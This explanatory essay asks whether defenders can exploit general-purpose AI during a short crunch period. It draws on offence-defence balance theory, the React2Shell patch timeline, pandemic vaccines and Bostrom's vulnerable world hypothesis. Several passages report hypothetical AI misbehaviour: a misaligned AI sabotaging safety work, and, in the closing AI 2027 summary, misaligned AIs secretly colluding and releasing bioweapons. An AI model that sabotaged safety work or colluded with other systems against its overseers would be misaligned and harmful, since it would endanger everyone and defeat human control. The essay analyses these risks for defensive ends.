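# Can defenders turn a general-purpose technology to their advantage in a short crunch period?

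## The question and its terms

A general-purpose technology, such as the car, the computer or artificial intelligence, has uses across the whole economy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. This breadth makes a general-purpose technology hard to reserve for one side of a conflict. For example, a model that finds flaws in computer code can find them for both the company that owns the code and a gang that wants to break in.

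Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed the resulting problem in an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. On her reading of their public statements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AI to keep later AI safe. Cotra admitted that such a plan can sound crazy, "expecting the thing that's creating the problem to solve the problem", but she thought the practice was an old one and gave cars and computers as examples. She worried that with AI, defenders might have 12 months, two years or six years before events moved too fast for them to keep up.

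The question is whether defenders can still turn a general-purpose technology to their advantage, as they have in the past, when they have very little time. The answer depends on what a defence costs and how long it takes, two things people often conflate.

### What the offence-defence balance measures

Military scholars have long studied the cost side under the name "offence-defence balance". *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for wars over land as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

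The same division works for other kinds of attack. Suppose a gang must spend $3 million to break into the network of a bank that spends $1 million on guarding it. The balance is 3:1 in the bank's favour. A new tool that lets the gang break in for $500,000 moves the balance to 1:2, in the gang's favour. If the bank can use the tool too, and gets its old level of protection for about $170,000, the balance returns to roughly 3:1. People who hope to turn a technology to the defenders' advantage want that last change or a better one, but neither is guaranteed.

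Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, put the definition in a more general form. Write A for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests, and F(A, D) for the degree of success the attacker can expect. Pick a level of success, S*, that matters. The balance is then

min{A : F(A, D) = S*} / D

or in words, the smallest investment that buys the attacker that much success, divided by what the defender has spent. (Garfinkel and Dafoe print the fraction the other way up, so that a larger number means an easier attack.) Written like this, the balance can shift simply because the defender spends more, with no new technology at all. If $3 million just overcomes $1 million, it does not follow that $6 million just overcomes $2 million. The balance also depends on S*. Breaking into a power company's office computers and blacking out a city are different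 attacks, and they have different prices.

The balance also differs between opponents. The blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries in its series on misconceptions about the balance. To seize half of a neighbour's land, one country must spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour, but only half as much as a neighbour with a long, exposed coast.

Real cost figures are rarer, but estimates exist for Stuxnet, a computer worm designed by the United States and Israel that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. According to a summary by ISSF, an online forum on international security, Rebecca Slayton estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. That ratio of roughly ten to one favoured defence, but the attack still went ahead. Both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme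 at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to worry about these costs. Slayton's paper, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, concludes that any measurement has to include the value of an operation to each side as well as its cost, and that the skill of the organisations involved matters a good deal. A balance that favours defence makes attacks more expensive, which will deter a gang with a limited budget more reliably than a government.

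### Crunch period, window and margin

F(A, D) compares an attack and a defence that both already exist. It leaves out when each becomes available, and the worry about AI is that the attack may come first.

The crunch period is the time between AI greatly speeding up AI research and AI becoming too powerful or too widespread to contain. Cotra calls it "crunch time" and thinks that, by default, it might take about 12 months to go from automated AI research to systems that nobody could control. Such a period may not happen. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes disagreement among experts about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but treats it as plausible enough to justify preparing now.

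A window is the time defenders have between getting a useful tool and facing the harm that the tool enables at scale. Each window applies to one particular threat and is shorter than the crunch period. For illustration, a two-year crunch period could contain a three-month window for attacks on software and an 18-month window for engineered viruses. Cotra's plan needs a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or a year without any special effort to slow things down.

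The margin is the window minus the time defenders need to put a working defence in place. If the window is 12 months, a defence that takes nine months has a margin of three months, while one that takes 15 months has a margin of minus three and comes too late. The margin can therefore be negative even when the balance favours defenders. For example, a vaccine that costs a few cents a dose has an excellent cost ratio, but if the first doses arrive in the autumn, it does nothing for people who caught the disease in the spring.

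Faster attackers reduce the margin by shortening the window. Defenders can increase it by working faster or by doing some of the work before the window opens. Cotra gives stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines as an example of such early work, because stockpiles take a long time to build and AI may not help much with building them once they are needed.

### The five steps of a defence

To put a defence in place, somebody has to notice the threat, design a counter to it, test the counter, produce it in quantity and get it used. These five steps can overlap, so the whole process may take less time than the steps would take one after another, but skipping a step usually makes the defence worse.

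A software patch can get through the early steps in days. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw let an outsider run code on a website's server without logging in. The React team later published the dates (React 2025). Security researchers at Meta confirmed the flaw on 30 November, and on 1 December the team had a fix and began validating it with companies that host websites. On 3 December it put the fix on npm, the public library from which developers download code, and announced the flaw publicly. Producing copies cost next to nothing, since a patch is a file that anyone can copy.

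Getting the fix installed went much worse, because each site's owner had to install the new version. Attackers began probing for unpatched sites within hours of the announcement, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, accidentally took down its own services while rushing out protection, which shows how hurried testing can cause outages (The Stack, *React2Shell FUD loathing and mass exploitation*, 2025). Nine days after the announcement, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell vulnerability crisis escalates* (2025) relayed a count of more than 165,000 internet addresses at risk, over half of them still without the patch. By then, attackers had broken into more than 50 organisations. Meanwhile, React (2025) had disclosed further flaws in the same components, and its first fix for one of these was incomplete,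 so the team had to design, test and publish another.

The flaw and the patch were the same for everyone, but the margin depended on how quickly each owner upgraded. Counting from Davidson's report, defenders had about four days before attacks began. An owner who upgraded within hours of the announcement had a margin of about zero. More than half of the exposed addresses still lacked the defence after nearly two weeks, so by a rough estimate their margin was worse than minus one week.

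In the 2009 influenza pandemic, a vaccine went through the same steps over a period of months. *The 'Influenza' Vaccine Used during the Samoan Pandemic of 1918*, a history of a much earlier vaccine, includes the 2009 case for comparison. The virus was noticed quickly, and early reports from Mexico made it look highly lethal. Any new vaccine has to go through clinical trials, which set a minimum time for the response. Production added to the delay because manufacturers still grew the vaccine in hens' eggs, and the chosen strain grew slowly in them. By the time the vaccine was ready, the pandemic in the United States was largely over and the panic had mostly passed, and uptake was low.

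A fixed-time step is a part of a defence that faster thinking does not shorten much, such as a clinical trial. Building factories, installing equipment and reaching political decisions are often fixed-time steps too. In the React case, the design took about a day, so a tool that only made design faster would have saved very little. A tool that found the flaw a month earlier might have saved a great deal.

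A model from the same pandemic shows how much a few weeks can matter. *Optimal Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Allocation Strategies for the Canadian Population* compared two ways of deciding who should get the vaccine first, with vaccination always starting on 15 November 2009. If the epidemic peaked in October, neither was likely to change the outcome much. Every strategy became more effective with each month that the epidemic came later.

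### What success would mean

People who say that defenders can "turn the balance" may mean that attacks will become rarer, that attacks will continue at the same rate but do less damage, or that the world will avoid catastrophe but still suffer a good deal of lesser harm.

The literature does not separate these well. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)* collects uses of the term that refer to the incentive to attack, spending, the extent of the damage and difficulty. Fewer attacks and less damage may well go together, but they don't have to. When React announced its patch, attempts on websites went up sharply, while the sites that had already upgraded were safe from that flaw. Counting attacks would have made it look like a bad week for defence, even though counting losses at the upgraded sites would have made it look like a good one.

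Each outcome also calls for different evidence. Police records or insurance claims can show whether attacks have become rarer or less harmful. Avoiding catastrophe is harder to establish, because the event either has not happened yet or happens only once. A single engineered pandemic would count as a catastrophe even in a year when every other kind of attack declined, whereas ten thousand small frauds would not. In the notation above, this distinction depends on where S* is set, and a defence that does well at one setting may do badly at another.

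The third outcome matters most for a crunch period. Cotra wants AI labour to go into protection before AI becomes uncontrollably powerful or creates unacceptable levels of risk, and that goal could be met even with plenty of ordinary crime. Most of the historical evidence concerns the other two outcomes, so an argument from falling burglary losses to safety from engineered viruses needs an extra step to connect them.

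### The main positions

*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises Maxwell Tabarrok's view that AI may leave the balance between attack and defence about where it was, as earlier advances in computing and biology did. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies instead of relying mainly on holding back harmful ones. The Course Correct accepts a careful version of that policy but denies that there is a single balance to shift, and would put more effort into alliances and political institutions. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI often favours the attacker, above all in biology and against critical infrastructure.

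Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* adds that organisations benefit from the shift towards defenders only if they invest in their own defence.

Cotra is fairly optimistic that early AI systems can help manage the risks of the next ones, provided that developers move a large share of AI labour from making AI more capable to protective work. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that some people who expect alignment to be very hard find such a plan close to self-contradictory, because a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) might sabotage the work. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would lengthen the crunch period, replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development (interview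 presented by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

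## The argument from history that defenders catch up

Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but they also helped the police chase criminals. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra gives this as a mundane example of people using a technology against the problems it caused. Her other example is computers, which hackers use to break into systems and defenders use to monitor networks automatically and look for flaws before anyone exploits them. She doubts anyone could now imagine a police force without computers.

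Cotra also suggests that people overlook this because they find it harder to picture the responses to a future technology's problems in detail than the problems themselves. Someone worried about the first fast vehicles might have thought of getaway drivers but not of patrol cars. A forecast made this way will be too pessimistic even if every harm in it is realistic. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, notes that past forecasts of changes in the offence-defence balance often failed. That fits Cotra's point, although forecasts can also fail by being too optimistic.

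She advises anyone worried about a technology to ask early how to use it against the problems it creates. She does not think the example of cars settles the question for AI, because there was never a risk that cars would speed up every other technology at once.

### Tabarrok's evidence

Two examples are weak evidence, since it is easy to pick technologies that turned out well. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) examines broader evidence from war, computing and biology.

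For war, Tabarrok uses a chart of war deaths as a share of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. He asks what theory of the offense-defense balance could explain why about the same share of people died in war in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Technology improved fairly smoothly over these centuries while deaths rose and fell in cycles, so he doubts that technology explains much of the variation.

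Tabarrok has no comparable series for computer attacks. He points out instead that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the online economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. People in the 1970s would probably have expected a disaster if they had known that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total, which he considers in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online.

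The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, but he has noticed no change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

Tabarrok still expects AI to transform society, much as the Industrial Revolution did, but he doesn't expect it to give small terrorist groups the power to take down the internet or destroy whole countries. He accepts that some threshold may lie ahead, or that AI may be unlike every earlier technology, but he thinks that people who believe this need a lot of evidence.

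### Why losses might return to normal

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A tool that makes attacks easier also leaves its users more exposed, so they have a reason to look for a defence against it.

*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives a fuller explanation, comparing fears about new weapons with the fear in the early 2000s that the world would run out of oil. Oil prices reached a record in 2008, but the predicted collapse never came, because high prices led people to find substitutes and new supplies. If oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel and a plastics manufacturer can use $150 of vegetable oil instead, the manufacturer pays $150, so the new oil price is only an upper limit on what the shortage costs.

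The essay applies the same reasoning to attacks. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any protection that works and costs less than the carriers it would otherwise lose. In the nineteenth century, assassins had to get close to a president because guns were inaccurate at long range. Once rifles could kill from half a kilometre away, the Secret Service bought an armoured car and put presidents behind bulletproof glass.

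So when attacks get cheaper, losses rise, or people expect them to. Protection that used to be a waste of money becomes worth buying, and defenders keep spending until more protection would cost more than it saves. In symbols, let V be the value of the target and p(D) the chance of losing it when the defender spends D. The defender wants to make

D + p(D) × V

as small as possible, and should therefore keep spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss, p(D) × V, by more than a dollar. This makes the carrier example a little less generous than it sounds. If the chance of losing the ship is only 1%, complete protection is worth up to $100 million, not $10 billion. The formula also allows for an unhappy result. If no affordable amount of spending reduces p(D) by much, the best choice is to spend nothing and accept the risk, or to give up the target.

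Even when this process works well, it restores the level of losses but not necessarily the balance. In the example of the gang and the bank, suppose that once the gang has its new tool, the bank must spend $4 million instead of $1 million to push the cost of a break-in back up to $3 million. Break-ins return to their old rate, but the balance has gone from 3:1 to 3:4, a change that somebody who only counted break-ins would miss.

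The process also needs spare resources, feedback from losses, and time. The bank, for example, needs another $3 million. A small hospital might be unable to pay for protecting its records even if they are worth far more than the protection costs.

Defenders need feedback to learn which attacks work and which protections fail. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, from The Course Correct, people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions, seeing what goes wrong and improving them, but nobody can safely do this with technologies that might cause a catastrophe. Nobody would want to learn about engineered pandemics the way a bank can learn from a hundred small thefts.

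The equilibrium theory predicts where spending will end up, but not when. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay, johnburidan, accepted that an equilibrium exists in the long run but thought the important question was "how long until we get there". In the short run, he wrote, costs fluctuate wildly, and so does which side is stronger. He credited the Mongols' advances in logistics for their 60-year advantage.

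### Whether deaths and damage measure the balance

In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, the most detailed reply to Tabarrok, Cullen O'Keefe objects that a worldwide death rate does not measure the balance, which differs from one pair of opponents to the next. Scholars expect more wars when attack is easy, but they also expect wars to last longer when defence is easy, and long wars can kill more people. In the First World War, for example, defenders had a strong advantage and the death rate was among the highest in the series.

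*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy (2021)* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As attack becomes easier, the states become first worse off, then better off, because wars become more likely but also smaller and less destructive. If that is right, deaths could stay level even when the offense-defense balance shifts a lot.

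O'Keefe would look at territory instead. Some scholars expect the number of states in a region to fall when attackers have the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. By this measure, the trend toward larger political units is very strong, but the measure is crude because states also grow through settlement and treaties.

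Ben Stewart, another commenter on Tabarrok's essay, listed technologies that most people think did shift the balance, including castles, the cannon that defeated them, machine guns and tanks. He concluded that technology can clearly favour one side without greatly changing how many people die in wars between states. He was more worried about violence by small groups, which can use a cheap weapon, such as a homemade bomb, to force the other side into very expensive precautions.

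The evidence on computers has a different flaw, as readers pointed out in a discussion of *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* on the forum LessWrong. People only put valuable things online if they can mostly protect them, so the internet will look fairly safe whatever the balance is. One reader gave the example of encryption. A couple of centuries ago, a single expert had a decent chance of breaking someone's code. In the Second World War, it took elite teams, and their success was uncertain. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break. The balance has therefore moved a long way towards defenders, and online shopping depends on that shift. Without it, people would do much less online, but that smaller internet might look just as safe. The encryption example weakens Tabarrok's claim that the balance is stable, but it is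 also one of the best examples for the optimists.

The biological record is short. One reader pointed out that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years when Tabarrok wrote. Before that, even a large fall in price would have left it too expensive for a terrorist with limited funds.

Some readers defended the argument by treating security as a market. They reasoned that if hacking became many times more powerful, people would spend more time writing code with fewer mistakes, as they have before. They also thought that countries give up a war once they have lost a certain number of people, which would explain why death rates have no clear trend. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, death rates measure the losses countries will tolerate, so they give little support to the claim that weapons technology doesn't change the balance between offense and defense.

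Tabarrok's explanation that attackers must also defend themselves works best for states. Wei Dai, commenting on his essay, noted that a person who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. The writer gwern made a related point about nuclear weapons large or radioactive enough to make much of the earth uninhabitable. He sees no serious doubt that countries could build them. They haven't because such weapons are useless to anyone who intends to go on living here, and fewer than ten countries have ever been in a position to choose. The absence of such a disaster so far is therefore little evidence of how well anyone could defend against one. O'Keefe extends the point to a misaligned AI, which might poison the air without needing any protection from it.

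### What the logarithmic scale hides

The chart of war deaths uses a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the death rate by ten. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives a rate of about 2 deaths in armed conflict per 100,000 people in both 1400 and 2000. In between, the rate reached about 150 during the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second.

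The death rate is the same at both ends, but its peak is a hundred times higher. In a world of eight billion people, a rate of 2 deaths per 100,000 would mean 160,000 deaths a year, and a rate of 200 would mean 16 million. On a logarithmic chart, the second rate is only two steps above the first.

The same scale can also make a decline look smaller than it was. The World Economic Forum's *War is killing fewer people than ever before* (2015) presented a similar chart as good news, and warned that the fall in death rates during the twentieth century was sharper than it looked. Whether the centuries since 1400 show no trend, a recent improvement or a series of disasters depends a good deal on which years one compares.

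O'Keefe agrees that the scale hides large swings, although he grants Tabarrok that the lack of a long-run trend is an interesting kind of stability. He is more concerned about the peaks. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, while several have since, and people who fear extinction care more about the worst case than the average. A reader replied that the peaks may have grown because wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the global rate. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point, and it weakens the case that weapons alone have made the worst wars worse.

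### From centuries to months

The war series is also a poor guide to anything that happens quickly. It comes from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, and Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) warns that the record is incomplete, especially for the distant past and for places outside Europe. Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and can easily believe it will grow by 20% or more (Our World in Data, *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run*, 2023).

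For a short crunch period, the bigger problem is that the yearly figures are averages. Brecke recorded deaths per conflict, and Our World in Data spreads each conflict's deaths evenly over the years it lasted. Suppose a new weapon kills 500,000 people in the first year of a five-year war, then the other side finds a counter and nobody else dies. The series would show 100,000 deaths in each of the five years, so neither the attacker's early success nor the defender's recovery would be visible.

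Better yearly data would help, but a long-run average would still not show how quickly defenders recover. Suppose attackers gain a sudden advantage and defenders remove half of what is left of it every five years. After 12 months 87% of the advantage remains, and after 50 years only 0.1% does. If defenders instead removed half every month, almost nothing would be left after a year. The balance would look equally stable over six centuries in both cases, but only the faster recovery would help defenders who had a year to respond.

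## The argument that a short period leaves no time to catch up

Cars spread over decades, so police and lawmakers had decades to respond. Cotra thinks AI may leave much less time. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she imagines the moment when AI has taken over nearly all research at a leading AI company. AI progress that people had expected over the next 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. This is why she calls the window "especially narrow".

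Her plan needs AI to take at least six months to go from useful to vastly superhuman. If a system did so within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice before it was too late. She doesn't think 12 months is enough either, and would rather spread the transition over 10 or 20 years.

Even a long window is no use if AI abilities arrive in an unlucky order. Cotra describes AI systems that are very good at improving AI but bad at everything else, so people know they have six months left but have no tool to use in that time. Wiblin, her interviewer, worried that a model that could design viruses might arrive before one that knew enough about medicine and society to work out countermeasures. He also imagined an AI that designs a protective device and tells people to make 10 billion of them, but can't help with the manufacturing. Cotra thinks this sort of gap is likely because developers can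 most easily train AI on tasks where success shows quickly, such as writing code that runs. Success takes much longer to show when the task is managing thousands of people through a year-long project.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

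If technology developed ten times as fast, people would have less time to respond, because they would not think, talk or learn any faster. Institutions with fixed schedules, such as terms of office, would not speed up either. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology developing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

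MacAskill and Moorhouse think something like this will probably happen once AI matches human researchers. They estimate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort would have to roughly double every year, reaching about 600 times its starting level. They then raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and still expect AI to exceed it easily. They argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but don't claim that such rapid progress would be worse overall than the usual kind.

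*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, has an even shorter timeline. AI systems go from automating AI research to far surpassing humans in about a year, while the world outside the data centres hardly changes. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, concludes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that there would be no time for a public campaign or for safety laws, so the outcome would depend on a few people inside the AI companies. Open-weight models in the scenario are a year or two behind the leading ones, so defenders who relied on them would still be using tools from before the acceleration.

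Organisations that want to move quickly can also be slow. Cotra says a grant at Open Philanthropy usually starts with a junior employee, who has to convince a manager, who has to convince someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. She thinks a sudden decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour might need a different process, but she doesn't know what it would look like.

### Why an equal speed-up is not neutral

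It might seem that a tool which speeds up attackers and defenders equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. This is only true if they have the same mix of work to do. Let R be the time that research takes at the old speed, s the factor by which AI speeds it up, and F the time taken by the fixed-time steps. The total time is then

T = R/s + F

The following numbers, in months, are invented for illustration.

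| | Research | Fixed-time steps | Total at old speed | Total with research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 24 | 12 | 36 | 14.4 |
| Attack | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |

At the old speed, the defence takes about five times as long as the attack. With faster research, it takes nine times as long as the attack, although both sides have the same tool. However fast research becomes, the defence takes at least 12 months because of its fixed-time steps. Giving defenders a larger speed-up than attackers, as Buterin's defensive acceleration aims to do, would help, but it could not reduce that minimum unless it also shortened those steps.

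An equal speed-up favours the side that spends a smaller share of its time on fixed-time steps. In the example, these steps make up a third of the defence (12 of 36 months) but a seventh of the attack (one of seven months). MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect such differences. They think AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology the most, and do less for fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. An attack on software can rely almost entirely on the faster fields, but developing a new medicine also requires slow experiments.

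The ratio can be misleading, though. If both sides start on the same day, the attack is ready and unanswered for 29 months at the old speed but only 12.8 months at the new one. Someone worried about one particular attack should therefore welcome the speed-up, even though the ratio gets worse.

The ratio matters more when attackers keep developing new attacks. Suppose they start a new attack whenever they finish one. Defenders begin work on the answer to each attack when attackers begin work on the attack, and they can work on several answers at once. The average number of attacks that are ready but unanswered is then the ratio minus one, which is about four at the old speed and eight at the new speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century is more like this case than like a single attack, because new dangers would also arrive faster.

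### Losses that are final

Defences have often come late without the delay causing a disaster. The argument from ruin is that people could recover from these delays because none of the losses were final. If an engineered disease killed almost everyone, or a misaligned AI took control for good, nobody would be able to apply what had been learned.

Suppose one country loses 1% of its wealth to attackers every year, while another has a 1% chance every year of losing everything for good. In the first year, their expected losses are the same. After a century, the first country still exists and has had a hundred chances to learn from its losses. The second has a 37% chance of having survived. Even if it has, it may have learned very little, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether its defences were good or it was lucky.

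In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care or wisdom. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

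Some losses were final for the people who suffered them. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, whose defenders did not catch up in time. A long-run world average could completely hide these losses, because its later figures include the descendants of both the survivors and the conquerors.

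The argument from ruin limits what past recoveries can prove, since everyone who studies them belongs to a civilisation that survived. It does not show how likely a final loss is.

### Technologies that may have no defence

The argument so far assumes that a defence exists but arrives late. Bostrom considers technologies for which there may be no defence. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and could hardly have removed all the materials from use. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

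Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

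A vulnerability in Bostrom's sense opens when somebody discovers a dangerous technology. It closes when people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable, or when people lose the ability to use the technology. If no protection is possible, it may never close. The calculation above does not apply in that case, because faster research would not produce a defence.

More time would still help in such a world, because the remaining responses are political. Bostrom thinks the general solution would be much stronger policing to stop attacks before they happen, together with effective global governance. A surveillance system able to support such policing would take many years to build, and international agreements can take decades. Yet the time between a danger becoming obvious and the deadline for dealing with it could be short. He writes that it "could even be negative" if people can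 deny the danger or if governments cannot explain it without spreading dangerous knowledge. He thinks the warning might be only hours or days in the worst cases.

These proposals are controversial. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people often misread Bostrom on mass surveillance. The commenter said Bostrom calls it necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions. This reading is a little too narrow, because Bostrom also says surveillance may be necessary whenever mass destruction becomes very easy. But he leaves open whether it would be desirable given its dangers, such as helping a future dictator.

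### Where the argument weakens

Attacks can have long fixed-time steps too. If the attack in the example needed 12 fixed months instead of one, it would take 18 months at the old speed and 12.6 at the new one. The defence would go from taking twice as long as the attack to taking about 14% longer, so the equal speed-up would help defenders. Attacks that need rare materials or factories, such as drone swarms, may be like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think drone swarms are currently much cheaper to build than to protect against, but someone still has to manufacture the drones.

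Alexander uses a wartime example to show roughly how long it takes to set up large-scale manufacturing. During the Second World War, the US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited funds and government support, and already knew how to build and staff factories. *AI 2027* argues that superhuman AI could manage a similar conversion in one year, but Alexander admits he is sceptical. Even one year would give defenders some time and a factory to look for. Defences that need factories would face the same delay, so it helps defenders most when the attack depends on heavy industry and the defence does not.

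The need for skill can also slow attackers down. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first require special equipment and training, and that an average person might not be able to use them for several years. During that time, laboratories could screen the few people with access more closely while governments prepared longer-term protections. AI might shorten this delay by teaching beginners what only experts know, so defenders cannot assume that it will last as long as it did for earlier technologies.

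A partial defence may also be enough. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects two others on average, and that a vaccine offering complete protection would take 14 months, which is far too late. If masks and better ventilation prevent 60% of infections, each person infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks without the vaccine.

The value of a partial defence depends on how many successful attacks a society can survive. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build a small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities might escape destruction, so stopping even half of the attempts would save many lives. If they could instead make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, and stopping half of the attempts would only delay this.

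For the same reason, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from such technologies by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and halving the group prevents a catastrophe only if that number lies between the group's new size and its old one. If one attacker is enough, halving a group of thousands makes almost no difference, and if it takes millions, the group was already too small.

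The most practical answer is to complete the fixed-time steps before the crunch period begins. The defence in the example would then need only its 24 months of research, which AI would shorten to 2.4 months. It would still arrive late, but by a little over three weeks instead of nearly 13 months. At tenfold speed, a month of fixed-time work done in advance saves a month during the crunch period, while a month of research done in advance saves only about three days.

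MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion about what to do now. They see limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster, but they would start early on institutions and treaties that take years to negotiate. Against engineered diseases, they suggest stockpiling advanced protective equipment, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors and building systems to detect new pathogens. All of these could help against a disease nobody has identified yet.

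Other fixed-time steps must wait until the threat is known. Defenders can prepare trial sites and factories in advance, for example, but they can't run a clinical trial of a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that many challenges of the century after 1925 were not close to foreseeable, even for someone trying hard to predict them. Early preparation can therefore remove much of the delay for dangers people can already describe, but it helps less with the unforeseen inventions that would make a compressed century most disorienting.

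## The reply that defenders speed up too

If AI packs a century of inventions into a decade, some of those inventions will be defences. Vitalik Buterin thinks frightening forecasts about AI tend to leave this out, and describe an attacker with a century of progress facing a defender who has only today's technology.

Buterin set out his view in late 2023 in a 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), it was a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the essay, Buterin shortened defensive acceleration to "d/acc". Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as adding that the "d" could also stand for "decentralized" or "differential". He objected that too many plans on both sides of the AI debate give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He prefers defences that many people in different places can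 run independently.

The idea has attracted some money. Alongside its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours advertised a programme that paid founders of defensive start-ups 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

Defensive acceleration shortens the time defenders need, but Buterin would also lengthen the window by holding back dangerous technology.

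### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

In the darker ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a misaligned AI that secretly makes a deal with its misaligned Chinese rival. The two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments trust. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

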